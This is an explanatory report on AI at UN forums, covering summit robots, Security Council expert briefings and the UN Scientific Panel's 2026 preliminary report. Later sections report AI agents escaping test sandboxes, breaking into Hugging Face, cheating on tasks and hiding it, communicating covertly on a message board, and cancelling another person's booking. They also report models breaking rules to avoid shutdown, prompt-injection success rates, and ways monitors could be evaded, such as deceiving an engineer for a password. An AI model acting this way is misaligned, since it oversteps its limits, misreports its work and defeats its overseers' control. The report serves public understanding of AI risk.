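Peter Kahn and colleagues (2012) had 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spend 15 minutes with a robot called Robovie, which hidden operators controlled. Afterwards, most of the children believed that the robot was intelligent and had feelings, though the 15-year-olds believed this less than the younger children did.

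These studies support LeCun's complaint, since Sophia and Ameca also rely on faces, greetings and eye contact. But the studies measured beliefs about a robot's mind, not about whether it could nurse a patient or run a ministry. Participants also met the robot in person, and a short news clip may have a weaker effect.

### The exhibits of 2025 and 2026

Bogdan-Martin seems to have taken the criticism seriously. At the opening of the 2025 summit, she asked people to teach the young "how to discern between performance and understanding", a skill that visitors also needed at many of the exhibits.

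Her closing speech, in Digital Watch's *Closing remarks* (2025), praised a paraplegic Brazilian who had driven a Formula One car through a brain-machine interface, a device that reads electrical activity in the brain and turns it into commands. She also said that AI could detect glucose levels from a person's voice, a "breakthrough" that might transform diabetes care in poor countries. She gave no error rate for either technology. The error rate matters a great deal for glucose detection, because a patient who injects insulin after a wrong reading can die. She did raise a different problem when she asked what else AI might hear if it can hear blood sugar.

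Other exhibits in 2025 had more modest aims. UN News (2025) lists an orchard robot, a toilet that sanitises itself and a drone system for monitoring wildlife and pests. Líder Empresarial's *Ai for Good 2025* mentions a smart cane meant as an alternative to guide dogs, and brain-computer interfaces that detect fatigue or help patients communicate when locked-in syndrome has left them conscious but almost completely paralysed. A researcher from Milan showed two small robots for mental health, one of which takes patients through a standard questionnaire. She called it "a very effective tool for engaging children". Even if it does engage children, that does not show that it can detect signs of depression.

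Photographers preferred the humanoids. The pictures in China Daily's *FORCE FOR PROGRESS* (2025) include a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, an assistant robot that smiles at visitors, and Sophia giving someone a high five. Xinhua's *AI for Good Global Summit 2026 kicks off in Geneva* (2026) covered the opening day in eight photographs, five of which show robots. One robot is dancing, one is doing martial arts, one is walking, and a robot dog from China Mobile, a sponsor in 2025, appears in two pictures. Of the other three photographs, two show crowds and one shows an art installation that turns brainwaves into patterns.

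Engineers can spend weeks preparing a robot to dance or perform martial arts on a flat floor. The routine looks like all-round agility, but it is poor evidence that the same robot could clear a table it has never seen before.

Exhibitors also use the Geneva summit in their publicity. After the 2026 summit, the robot brand PrimeBOT issued a German press release, OTS's *PrimeBOT präsentiert Robotik für den persönlichen Gebrauch* (2026), which names the United Nations in its headline. Exhibiting at the summit is not evidence of UN endorsement, though buyers might read the headline that way.

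### What a stage is good for

The best argument for the robots is that they attract media coverage. AP, AFP, Reuters and the BBC all covered the 2023 press conference, and AFP's story included a warning from Bogdan-Martin that AI could put millions of jobs at risk and lead to social unrest. Far fewer people would probably have read that warning without the robots. One commenter on Slashdot was unimpressed by the event but pointed out that it was informative for anyone who had only seen robots in films.

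A live show can also lower expectations. Anybody who watched the whole press conference saw expensive machines mishear simple questions and freeze. Exhibitors could give visitors much of the information a test would provide by posting the number of attempts and failures next to each machine, but a company would be reluctant to do this if other exhibitors nearby did not.

AI agents are much harder to show than robots. The 2026 programme included a session on them, according to *AI for Good 2026 returns to Geneva with robotics, physical AI* (Werner, 2026), but an agent at work is mostly text on a screen. It may be reading a company's files, rewriting its software or using its passwords, and a visitor would need to follow the code to be impressed or worried. The same show can therefore make robots look more capable than they are and software look less capable than it is. This had already happened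 in 2023, when Ameca used GPT-3 to answer questions from the press almost four months after OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4.

World leaders still favoured robots as an image of AI at the General Assembly in September 2026. Borenstein (2026) reports in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* that Guterres said killer robots must have no place in the future, while President Trump mocked people who think "that robots are going to attack us". Guterres was talking about machines that make life-and-death decisions, which is a real issue. But the new UN scientific brief on the risk of catastrophic harm was about AI agents, which do not need a physical body.

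## What experts have told UN meetings about AI risk and capability

Outside experts have spoken at UN meetings on AI since 2017, so some of their statements can now be compared with later events. The fullest records come from the first AI for Good summit and from four Security Council meetings between 2023 and 2026. For each Council meeting, the country holding the presidency that month chose the theme and invited the speakers.

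### Three forecasts from 2017

The ITU and the XPRIZE Foundation invited both enthusiasts and doubters to the first summit. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, expected AI to make better decisions than people across a wide range of activities, as IP-Watch (2017) reported from the first day, and this was partly why he worried. According to the ITU's report on the summit, he compared the problem to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. A machine that carries out instructions very well does harm when the instructions are wrong, and Russell said people have a long history of getting them wrong. For example, a hospital that told a scheduling program to cut average waiting times might find it turning away the patients who take longest to treat.

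Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, thought AI systems were much less capable than their publicity suggested. He estimated that they could do only tasks that take a person about a second of thought, and said that progress towards "true AI" had flatlined. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind today's AI, was more excited about uses such as finding cancer cells in colon polyps, but he too said that human-level AI was "very, very far" away.

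Marcus described the software of the time fairly well but was wrong about the pace of progress. Three days after the summit closed, researchers at Google published a paper on the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most of its successors. Bengio's statement is harder to judge because he didn't say how many years he meant, though he later told the Security Council that the speed of progress had surprised him. Russell's warning has held up best, partly because he gave no date.

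Marcus also wanted governments to build something like CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that more than 20 countries run together. In ITU's *Reality check*, he argues that it could build things no single laboratory can and work on problems that industry neglects. Robert Opp of the UN's World Food Programme asked who was going to pay for it, according to a second IP-Watch (2017) story. Governments have since tried smaller versions. GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, says the EU's public investment programme InvestAI and a Swiss computing network called ICAIN have both used the comparison to CERN.

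### The first Security Council briefing

In July 2023, Britain used its month as president of the UN Security Council to hold the Council's first formal meeting on AI, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Britain invited Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to the meeting. It was also preparing its own AI safety summit for that autumn.

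Clark asked the ambassadors to think of AI as a kind of labour that companies sell at the speed of a computer and that keeps getting cheaper and more capable. He thought governments shouldn't leave its development to a few competing firms, because whoever sells it gains political influence. He also said developers do not understand their own systems, as if they were "building engines without understanding the science of combustion", and may discover flaws only after release. He concluded, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), that governments must learn to test AI before they can regulate it. At the time there were no standards, or even best practices, for testing frontier models.

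The advice was sound, though a company might well prefer tests to stricter rules. Britain and the United States both announced institutes for testing frontier models that November. But more than three years after Clark's briefing, Sam Altman of OpenAI was still asking the Council for international standards to measure capabilities and assess risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

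Zeng told the Council that current AI systems have no real understanding and are "not truly intelligent". He still warned that AI could cause human extinction, in both the near and long term, because nobody has found a way to stop it from exploiting human weaknesses. AI could do this without being intelligent. For example, a program that understands nothing about war could still feed convincing lies to two hostile governments. But Zeng left a large gap in his argument by not explaining how such a failure would kill everyone.

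He suggested that the Council consider a working group on AI, but it has mostly held more similar meetings. He also objected that chatbots used phrases like "I think", as they still do, even though there is no "I" in the model.

### The optimists of 2024

When the United States held the presidency of the UN Security Council in December 2024, it invited Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had earlier criticized Sophia the robot.

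LeCun told the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024) that AI might bring "a new renaissance". He saw no evidence that current systems posed an existential risk, or even a much greater threat than search engines and textbooks. His reason was that current systems do not understand the physical world, have no persistent memory and "cannot really reason or plan". He expected later systems to surpass human intelligence, probably within a decade or two. He said they would stay under control because guardrails would shape their behaviour much as inviolable laws would shape a person's.

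The remark about reasoning was out of date within seven months, when models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The comparison with textbooks also became less apt after OpenAI's agents broke into a company's computers in 2026. That is still a long way from endangering humanity, so LeCun may well have been right about existential risk from the systems of 2024. His forecast about guardrails matters more, and he gave the Council no argument for it. He and Bengio both expect machines that surpass people, but Bengio thinks nobody yet knows how to keep them obedient.

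LeCun also had the interests of his employer, Meta, to look after. He said people had downloaded Meta's Llama models 650 million times, and he asked governments to make sure regulation did not hinder open-source models, which anyone can copy and modify.

Li was more concerned with who gets to do the research. Training AI takes so much computing power and data that a few corporations and countries do most of it. She asked for public investment and a multilateral research institute, which is close to what Marcus had proposed seven years earlier. She named bias, disinformation and the misuse of autonomous systems as dangers, but said researchers still had much to learn about their scale. The Council's introduction listed her posts at Stanford and her seat on a UN scientific board, but not World Labs, the company she had co-founded that year to work on spatial intelligence, a technology she praised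 in her briefing.

### Bengio and Choi in 2025

South Korea invited the next pair in September 2025. Bengio now chaired the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by more than 100 experts, and his view of the future had changed completely. If trends continued, he said, some AI systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in as little as five years, or perhaps ten. Scientists still did not know how to build AI that would always follow instructions, so it might end up permanently outside anyone's control. He asked governments to plan for this even if it was unlikely.

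In the transcript of the UN Security Council's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Bengio wrongly says OpenAI had concluded that hallucinations, the false statements that language models invent, are unavoidable with known designs. The OpenAI study, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argues that a model can avoid them by declining to answer, and that tests encourage them by rewarding a guess over an admission of ignorance. Bengio's larger point doesn't depend on this claim, but ambassadors had no easy way to catch the mistake.

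Yejin Choi, a Stanford computer scientist, questioned the belief that progress means ever larger models. Children learn common sense by watching the world, so she thought researchers should look for smaller systems that learn from far less data. She also said that leading models work badly in many languages and reflect narrow cultural assumptions, and that developers cannot fix these problems by patching the models afterwards. Two months earlier, the ITU's Doreen Bogdan-Martin had given an example of this, which appears in Digital Watch's *We are the AI Generation* (2025). Farmers in West Africa gave up on an app for diagnosing livestock that kept making mistakes because its developers had trained it on foreign breeds.

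Choi made no testable forecast, but the concentration she criticised has continued. In July 2026 Rein Tammsaar, an Estonian diplomat who co-chairs the Global Dialogue, told UN News that the frontier developers were "basically concentrated in two countries", the United States and China.

### The call for red lines

Bengio also told the Council about the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal he had signed that week. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, had announced it at the General Assembly on 22 September 2025. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what nobody may use it for, with a way to verify and enforce the agreement.

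More than 200 prominent people signed at the launch, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, former heads of state and a few employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The research centre that Russell founded at Berkeley was one of the three groups behind it.

The call lets governments choose the red lines, though its organisers suggested some, such as not giving AI control of nuclear weapons, not using it for mass surveillance, and not letting it copy itself without permission. Leaving the choice to governments made the call easier to sign, but it also means that an OpenAI employee and a human rights campaigner could both sign without agreeing to ban anything OpenAI sells.

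Verification is the other weak point. Bengio told the Council that because countries may not trust each other, they need technology to check compliance, which researchers are still developing. Forbidden AI systems are harder to detect than missiles because they can look like any other file. The United States had a more basic objection and rejected central international control of AI altogether.

By September 2026, 22 countries led by Norway and Finland had signed a separate call for mandatory testing, shared incident reports and work towards an international body to verify compliance. Governments would need most of these measures before they could enforce a red line, so the original deadline was probably too early.

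### The company heads of 2026

On 23 September 2026 France brought Bengio back to the Council, along with Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the incidents that preceded the meeting. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped the isolated environments in which the company was testing them and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. In May, OpenAI's agents had also been involved in an incident at RubyGems, a library of shared software. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests.

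Altman told the Council that companies should not build a system unless they have strong evidence that they can align it (make its goals match what people intend), monitor it and keep it safe. OpenAI had evidently not met the monitoring requirement two months earlier. In Xinhua's summary, Altman did not propose that anyone outside the companies should judge the evidence.

Amodei warned of biological weapons and of AI improving faster than its developers can control. He said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). But he also described a molecular machine that Anthropic had announced, which might lead to a new way of editing genes. He proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

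In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio acknowledges that many people suspect such warnings are a marketing stunt, but says independent experts have confirmed the behaviour. The Hugging Face case supports him, because the company that counted the agents' actions was the victim and had no OpenAI product to sell.

Bengio was more critical of the companies' claim that competition forces them to go fast. He said, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." Each company can slow down, but one that does so alone may lose its customers to the others. He seems to know this, since he added that the world shouldn't count on them to slow down. He asked governments to license frontier AI as they do medicines and aircraft, to require liability insurance, and to make developers show independent experts that a system is safe before they train it.

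### Motive, means and opportunity

Bengio explained how control might fail at another event that September. AI Safety Connect, which organises meetings on AI safety during the General Assembly, had invited about 300 politicians, diplomats, executives and researchers to UN Headquarters. *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), a Manila Times story republished by ChinaTechNews, summarises his argument. Serious risk arises when three conditions come together:

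- The system has a misaligned goal, meaning one that people did not intend.
- It has enough capability to pursue that goal.
- Its environment allows it to act.

These three conditions are much like the motive, means and opportunity that detectives look for. All three have to hold at once, so removing any one would be enough. But Bengio doubts that the second and third will stay within human control. Companies are deliberately raising capability. Cybersecurity and human monitoring restrict the environment, and he considers both necessary, but a capable enough system could get around them, perhaps by deceiving a person instead of defeating the technology. For example, an agent confined to a test computer could send a tired engineer a plausible message asking for a password. If capabilities keep growing and nobody solves alignment, he said, it is "almost certain" that some systems will get through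 our defences.

There is good evidence for misaligned goals, if "goal" is meant in a modest sense. According to Bengio, the agents escaped to cheat on their assigned tasks and changed their answers to hide it. People had asked them to do well on the tasks, but not to do any of this. This looks more like Russell's Midas problem than like a machine with ambitions of its own. Newsday describes a smaller, everyday case in which Andrew Bird, a technologist in Australia, asked Claude to get him into a popular gym class and then to move him up the waiting list. Claude cancelled the booking of the person at the top of the list.

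An agent whose only goal is a good score, or a place in a gym class, has no obvious reason to resist its operators for years. The usual reply is that even such a goal could give it a reason to resist, because almost any task is easier to finish if nobody switches the agent off. That is plausible in theory, but the incidents of 2026 are weak evidence of such persistent resistance. Some break-ins during security tests may not involve a misaligned goal at all, since an agent ordered to attack a practice system could mistake a real one for it.

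Capability is harder to judge. The agents broke into an AI company, which is more than most people can do. To escape control for good, they would also need to find computers to run on, pay for them, and stay hidden from people searching for the agents. Bengio himself has argued that AI performs so unevenly that experts should assess its risks one capability at a time, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*. His phrase "smart enough" instead treats capability as a single quantity.

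"Almost certain" also assumes that attackers will gain more from better AI than defenders will. Bengio may be right, but the Manila Times account contains no argument for this. The best reason to think so is probably that agents will have so many chances to cause harm. If an agent does something dangerous in only one task in a million, and companies run ten million tasks a day, there would be ten dangerous acts a day, and a defence would have to stop every one that could do serious damage.

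People have the most control today over an agent's environment. A company can keep an agent off the internet, give it no passwords and have a person approve every payment, without solving alignment. These limits make the product less useful, so the choice is partly commercial. A list of dangerous permissions can also easily miss something, such as access to an old message board. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and left 18,000 posts on a German message board. They were using it to communicate with each other during a task that involved retrieving information from the web.

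The argument is a strong warning about where AI is heading, but a weaker reason to rely on alignment alone. Even if Bengio is right that restrictions on access will eventually fail, they could prevent a great deal of harm over the next few years.

The three conditions also cover less than "serious AI risk", because they describe only loss of control. A terrorist could use an obedient AI system to design a virus without the system having a bad goal of its own. Bengio listed misuse and the concentration of power as separate threats in his Council speech. The political scientist Ian Bremmer puts more weight on these other threats. GZERO Media's *The real risk of AI is how humans use it* (2026) argues that the biggest risks may come from human choices and not the technology itself. Ressa told UN News that information integrity was "the core of the battle", because a country whose people cannot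 tell fact from fiction cannot have a democracy.

Bengio said at the forum that alignment is solvable. He proposes building AI that has no goals in the world. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025), he calls such systems "Scientist AIs" and suggests using them to monitor agents and block dangerous actions. This would directly address the first condition, and it deserves research funding. But customers want agents that do things, so companies will probably keep building them, and nobody yet knows whether a monitor without goals could keep up with a much more capable agent. Bengio has a stake in whether this works, though apparently not a commercial one. LawZero, the non-profit he founded to develop the idea, had raised $30 million from philanthropic donors when it launched, according to Fortune (2025).

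### Do these speakers represent their field?

The nine experts who briefed the Council at these four meetings were a narrow group. Seven worked for American companies or universities, and the other two were Bengio in Canada and Zeng in China. Five came from AI companies, two of them from Anthropic, and Li had co-founded an AI company the year she spoke. Nobody came from Africa, Latin America or India. None specialised, as Abeba Birhane does, in the harm AI is already doing to people such as welfare claimants.

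The hosts' choices tended to suit their own plans. Britain wanted to talk about safety before its safety summit, and the United States gave the floor to an American company's scientist who opposed heavy regulation. AI Safety Connect, which focuses on AI safety, had Bengio as a keynote speaker in 2025 as well, according to Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*. This doesn't make the speakers wrong, but a delegate who heard only LeCun in 2024, or only the four briefers of 2026, would have had a poor idea of how much experts disagree.

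In May 2024, the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI surveyed experts from its own networks about the next 18 months, and published the results in *Governing AI for Humanity*. About 350 people in 68 countries replied. Around seven in ten were concerned or very concerned that harm from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in that time. Loss of control was one of more than a dozen risks listed, alongside disinformation, surveillance and damage to the environment. The survey is getting old, and people who already advise the UN on AI may be more worried about it than others.

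In a larger survey in late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group in California, asked more directly about extinction. They questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. This suggests that Bengio's concern was fairly common among researchers even then, and more typical than LeCun's confidence.

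The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main scientific societies, published a more recent survey of 475 people, mostly academics, in March 2025. In it, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. This put them closer to Choi and LeCun than to the heads of the AI companies. About 70% opposed halting research on such systems until people could fully control them. Bengio's demand that developers prove a system safe before training it could amount to a halt if nobody can supply the proof, so many of his colleagues would probably have objected to it.

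All three surveys predate the agent incidents of 2026. Over eight years, Bengio's estimate changed from "very, very far" to "five years, maybe 10", and other researchers may well have changed their minds since the surveys.

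## How the UN's scientific panel assesses AI, and how independent it is

The Scientific Panel's 40 members review existing research on non-military AI, try to agree on what it shows, and present the result to every government at once. They do not run experiments, and their mandate does not allow them to prescribe policy. Their work is slower than a Security Council briefing, in which an expert chosen by the host government gives a personal opinion.

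### Choosing 40 people

An open call for members in the autumn of 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. That is about 65 applications for each seat. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates, the Inquirer reports. Guterres then recommended 40 people to the General Assembly, which appointed them in February 2026 despite American objections.

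The reviewers looked for expertise in AI and related fields, and for a balance of disciplines, regions and sexes. The UN gave "due consideration" to nominations from Member States. The panel has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany each have two members, the most any country may have. Eight members come from Africa, which had supplied none of the nine experts at the Security Council's four AI briefings.

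The list groups members by nationality, though, not workplace. Hoda Heidari, listed under Iran, works at Carnegie Mellon University, and Adji Bousso Dieng, listed under Senegal, works at Princeton. They may well know more about conditions in those countries than their colleagues do, but the panel has closer ties to North American universities than the list suggests. The FAQ does not explain how the reviewers weighed a strong computer scientist against an equally strong lawyer, or how much a government's nomination helped.

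South Centre (2026), a research organisation of developing countries, notes that members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each has promised not to take instructions from any government. They must also disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict.

### Four months to a first report

At their first meeting, in March, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and settled for a vague resolution. The co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs therefore had to work out how members would choose evidence, settle disputes and handle conflicts of interest, with a report due in July.

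The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) ends by describing how it was drafted. Members held more than 60 online meetings and one three-day meeting in person, and sorted their findings into seven domains. They could form working groups and consult outside experts informally. Nine rapporteurs from UN bodies helped them, including three from UNESCO and two from the ITU. The panel left wider consultation with outside experts for later and mentions no external review of the draft, which may explain some odd references.

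The UN does not review or approve the findings, but UN bodies compete with one another for mandates and money, as Oweke points out, and some of their staff helped with the text. The panel's Preliminary Report starts from the premise that the UN is "the foremost global forum" for risks of this size, and later calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between developers, governments and scientists. Both statements are defensible, but a sceptic would want to know whether UN staff drafted them.

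The panel's mandate also requires it to document scientific disagreement. It does this fairly well for disputes in the literature, such as those over productivity, but not for disputes among its own members. A disclaimer describes the text as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in every point. The report includes no dissenting notes, so readers cannot tell how many of the 40 members accept that poor risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its*, object that the panel smoothed over its disagreements.

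Because the panel may not prescribe policy, it can write that AI models fail more often in some languages, but not that governments must pass a law about it. Members did not always follow this rule. They wrote that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to develop safer systems, which is a recommendation in the ordinary sense. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* objects more broadly that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is already political. That is true, but the ban still has an effect. Bengio asked the Security Council in September to license frontier AI, and the Preliminary Report contains no such request.

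### Rising scores and doubtful tests

The panel published the Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The first domain in the Preliminary Report is the science of AI, and the main finding there is that capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure them.

The evidence for growth comes largely from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, it rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. The panel also cites METR, an American group that measures how long a software task an AI agent can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. That length has been doubling every four to seven months.

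The panel then gives good reasons to be careful with such numbers. The answers to a test may have been in a model's training data. Many tests have become too easy to distinguish a very good model from a better one. Some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Developers also design most of the safety tests for their own models and largely decide which results government experts see.

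Tucker and colleagues say the panel relies on this kind of evidence without explaining how it corrects for it. The criticism is a little unfair to METR and Epoch AI, the research group that compiled the scores, since neither sells models. But OpenAI commissioned much of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems, and the panel does not mention this.

The complaint fits the pages on cybersecurity better. They describe Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in video software that automated tools had missed five million times. Firefox's developers used to fix 20 to 30 security bugs a month, but in April 2026, with the model's help, they fixed 423. The panel calls this a 1,000% surge, although by its own figures the number rose at least fourteenfold.

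flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on a personal blog, points out that all this comes from Anthropic's own pages and from Mozilla, which took part in the project. The references bear this out. The findings are still easier to check than most, because software projects publish their repairs. But the panel should have told readers that it was taking a developer's word for a developer's product, a few pages after warning about exactly that.

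### Agents and safeguards

The panel's strongest warnings, in its chapters on security and governance, are about AI agents. It writes that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow instructions, and that some systems broke safety rules in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. Outsiders can also take over agents. When attackers hid commands in documents that coding agents would read, the agents carried out the commands in up to 84% of attempts.

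One of the panel's central claims is that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems remain underdeveloped. This is very probably still correct, and the break-in by OpenAI's agents a few weeks later supported it. But the governance chapter cites a 2015 paper for the claim, which cannot show what methods exist in 2026.

The panel discusses several safeguards and finds a limit to each:

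- **Reading a model's written reasoning** can reveal a bad plan, but only if that reasoning is what actually drives the model.
- **Looking for signs of dishonesty inside the model** requires access to its internal workings, which companies would have to grant to outside testers.
- **Monitoring after release** works for a model on the developer's own servers. It works poorly for open-weight models, which people can download and run without the developer seeing anything.
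- **Human approval** does not automatically improve results. The panel would keep people for uncertain cases, ethical judgement and work that nobody can yet check automatically.

More than 40 types of rules and voluntary commitments for AI exist, but few include a way to measure whether they work. Tucker and colleagues think the panel is too quick to dismiss laws already in force, such as the EU's AI Act. However, the panel says it knows little about how effective such rules are, which is more careful than calling them failures.

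The panel reports that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered organisms as biological weapons. The size of the risk and the conditions under which someone could cause a pandemic remain "poorly understood". The panel left out military programmes to develop such weapons.

### Benefits, jobs and the environment

In health, education, farming and science, the panel finds that AI gets the best results when it does one well-defined job inside an institution that already works. In India, AI helped screen over 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. This saved patients' sight because a care network treated those who tested positive.

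An experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye supports a similar point about teaching. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, and students with a version that gave hints did 127% better. But in a later test, the students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those without AI, a harm that the version with hints reduced.

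Another claim about schools has much weaker support. The panel writes that AI tools brought gains when teachers were well prepared, and cites a 2017 study of the One Laptop per Child programme. That study was about laptops in rural Peru, and it found no improvement in mathematics or language scores.

The panel is most cautious about the economy. Estimates of what AI will add to productivity range from under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output grows tenfold while wages collapse. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, whereas a Danish study found almost no effect on jobs, hours or pay. The panel treats this difference as evidence that institutions matter. That may be right, but the American figure covers only the youngest workers, so the two studies might have measured different groups.

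The executive summary is less careful than the chapter on the economy. It says over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The chapter says roughly 60%, uses 1940 as the baseline, and specifies that the figure covers only the United States. A policymaker who read only the summary could easily mistake it for a global figure.

The panel finds that data centres are using more energy and water and producing more emissions and electronic waste. It cannot give a reliable total because there is no standard way to report any of this over an AI system's whole life.

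### Persuasion, children and languages

The human rights chapter is mostly about manipulation. The panel cites experiments in which extra training made a language model up to 51% more persuasive. Between 15% and 40% of the claims from models trained this way were probably misinformation, and people found the false claims as convincing as the true ones.

The effect on real elections is much less certain. The Preliminary Report refers early on to documented cases of elections "being heavily influenced" by deepfakes of candidates, but its later case study only partly supports this. Researchers counted 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries in one year, but the count doesn't measure their effect on votes. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election, but the panel acknowledges that the social media platform's role is disputed and that experts disagree about AI's part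 in such cases.

It cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. It also links several deaths to chatbots that flatter and agree with their users, but the claim that the chatbots caused those deaths is an allegation by families in court.

The chapter on culture gives examples of errors in machine translation into Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia. Machine translation has rendered "smallpox" as "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides".

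Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel defines AI as if nobody had made it. The definition describes machines that "perceive, learn and act" and leaves out developers. The panel's wording does obscure their role in places. For example, it writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy" to prolong conversations, when companies trained them on ratings from people who like agreement. But the panel also traces most harm from manipulative systems to design and deployment decisions, as Salvaggio acknowledges, and it devotes a section to the few firms that make them.

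Tucker and colleagues suspect that the emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophe reflects the interests of the panel's best-known members. The executive summary and press release do give that impression, but in the full text, languages, jobs, schools, children and disinformation take up far more space than loss of control. Disinformation is Ressa's subject, so if the co-chairs influenced the priorities, both seem to have done so.

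### Bengio's other report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition appeared in February. The report and the UN panel have different origins, and both differ from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which many people had in mind when they asked for a scientific panel on AI.

| | UN Scientific Panel | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
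| Who asked for it | The General Assembly | Governments at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain | Governments and two UN bodies |
| Who writes it | 40 appointed experts, with help from UN staff | More than 100 experts under Bengio, with a British secretariat | Hundreds of scientists |
| Subject | Benefits and risks of all non-military AI | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Climate change, its effects and possible responses |
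| Governments' part in the text | None | Their nominees comment on drafts | They review drafts and approve the summary |
| Pace | Yearly, plus briefs | Yearly, plus updates | Six to seven years |

Neither AI report officially recommends policies, and their main conclusions are similar. According to both, capabilities are advancing quickly but unevenly, developers know far more than governments, and safeguards are unreliable. Both also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments risk relying on weak evidence if they act early and being too late if they wait.

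The UN panel took the evidence dilemma from the International AI Safety Report, so their agreement on it is weaker confirmation than if the two scientific bodies had reached the same view separately. The panel cites that report at seven points and lists it twice in its references, under different numbers.

The earlier report was more precise about loss of control. It said that current systems lacked the capabilities for such a scenario but were improving in relevant areas, and that experts disagreed about how likely it was. The UN panel wrote in July that the risk "grows significantly" as systems get more freedom to act, but did not say how far away the danger was. The panel's report is more useful on small languages, farming and work in poorer countries, which the earlier report covers thinly or not at all. This breadth is probably the best argument for having a second report.

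### What changes when governments approve the text

At the IPCC, scientists write a long report and draft a short summary for policymakers. Delegates from member governments then meet and go through the summary line by line until nobody objects. The scientists attend and can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters.

Governments can still remove accurate information. In Berlin in 2014, they cut graphs of emissions by country income group from a summary because the graphs could have affected later negotiations over who should pay. The graphs stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read. But a government that has approved every sentence finds it awkward to dispute the science later.

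Members of the UN's AI panel wrote that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China 15%, and that such concentration could enable "authoritarian capture". If governments had needed to approve that sentence, delegates from either country might have disputed it at length. But since no government approved it, any government can ignore it without contradicting itself. Oweke reports that developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance, but richer countries strongly opposed any channel for influence.

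The IPCC's fixed terms for probability would be worth copying, whatever governments think. In IPCC reports, "likely" means a chance of at least 66%. The AI panel has no such scale, so when it writes that something "may" lead to catastrophe, one reader can take this to mean one chance in a thousand and another one chance in three.

### Two briefs in two months

The panel can also publish thematic briefs between its yearly reports. This makes it much faster than the IPCC, but Oweke notes that the briefs receive less scientific scrutiny. The panel released the first one as an "advance unedited version" on 21 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

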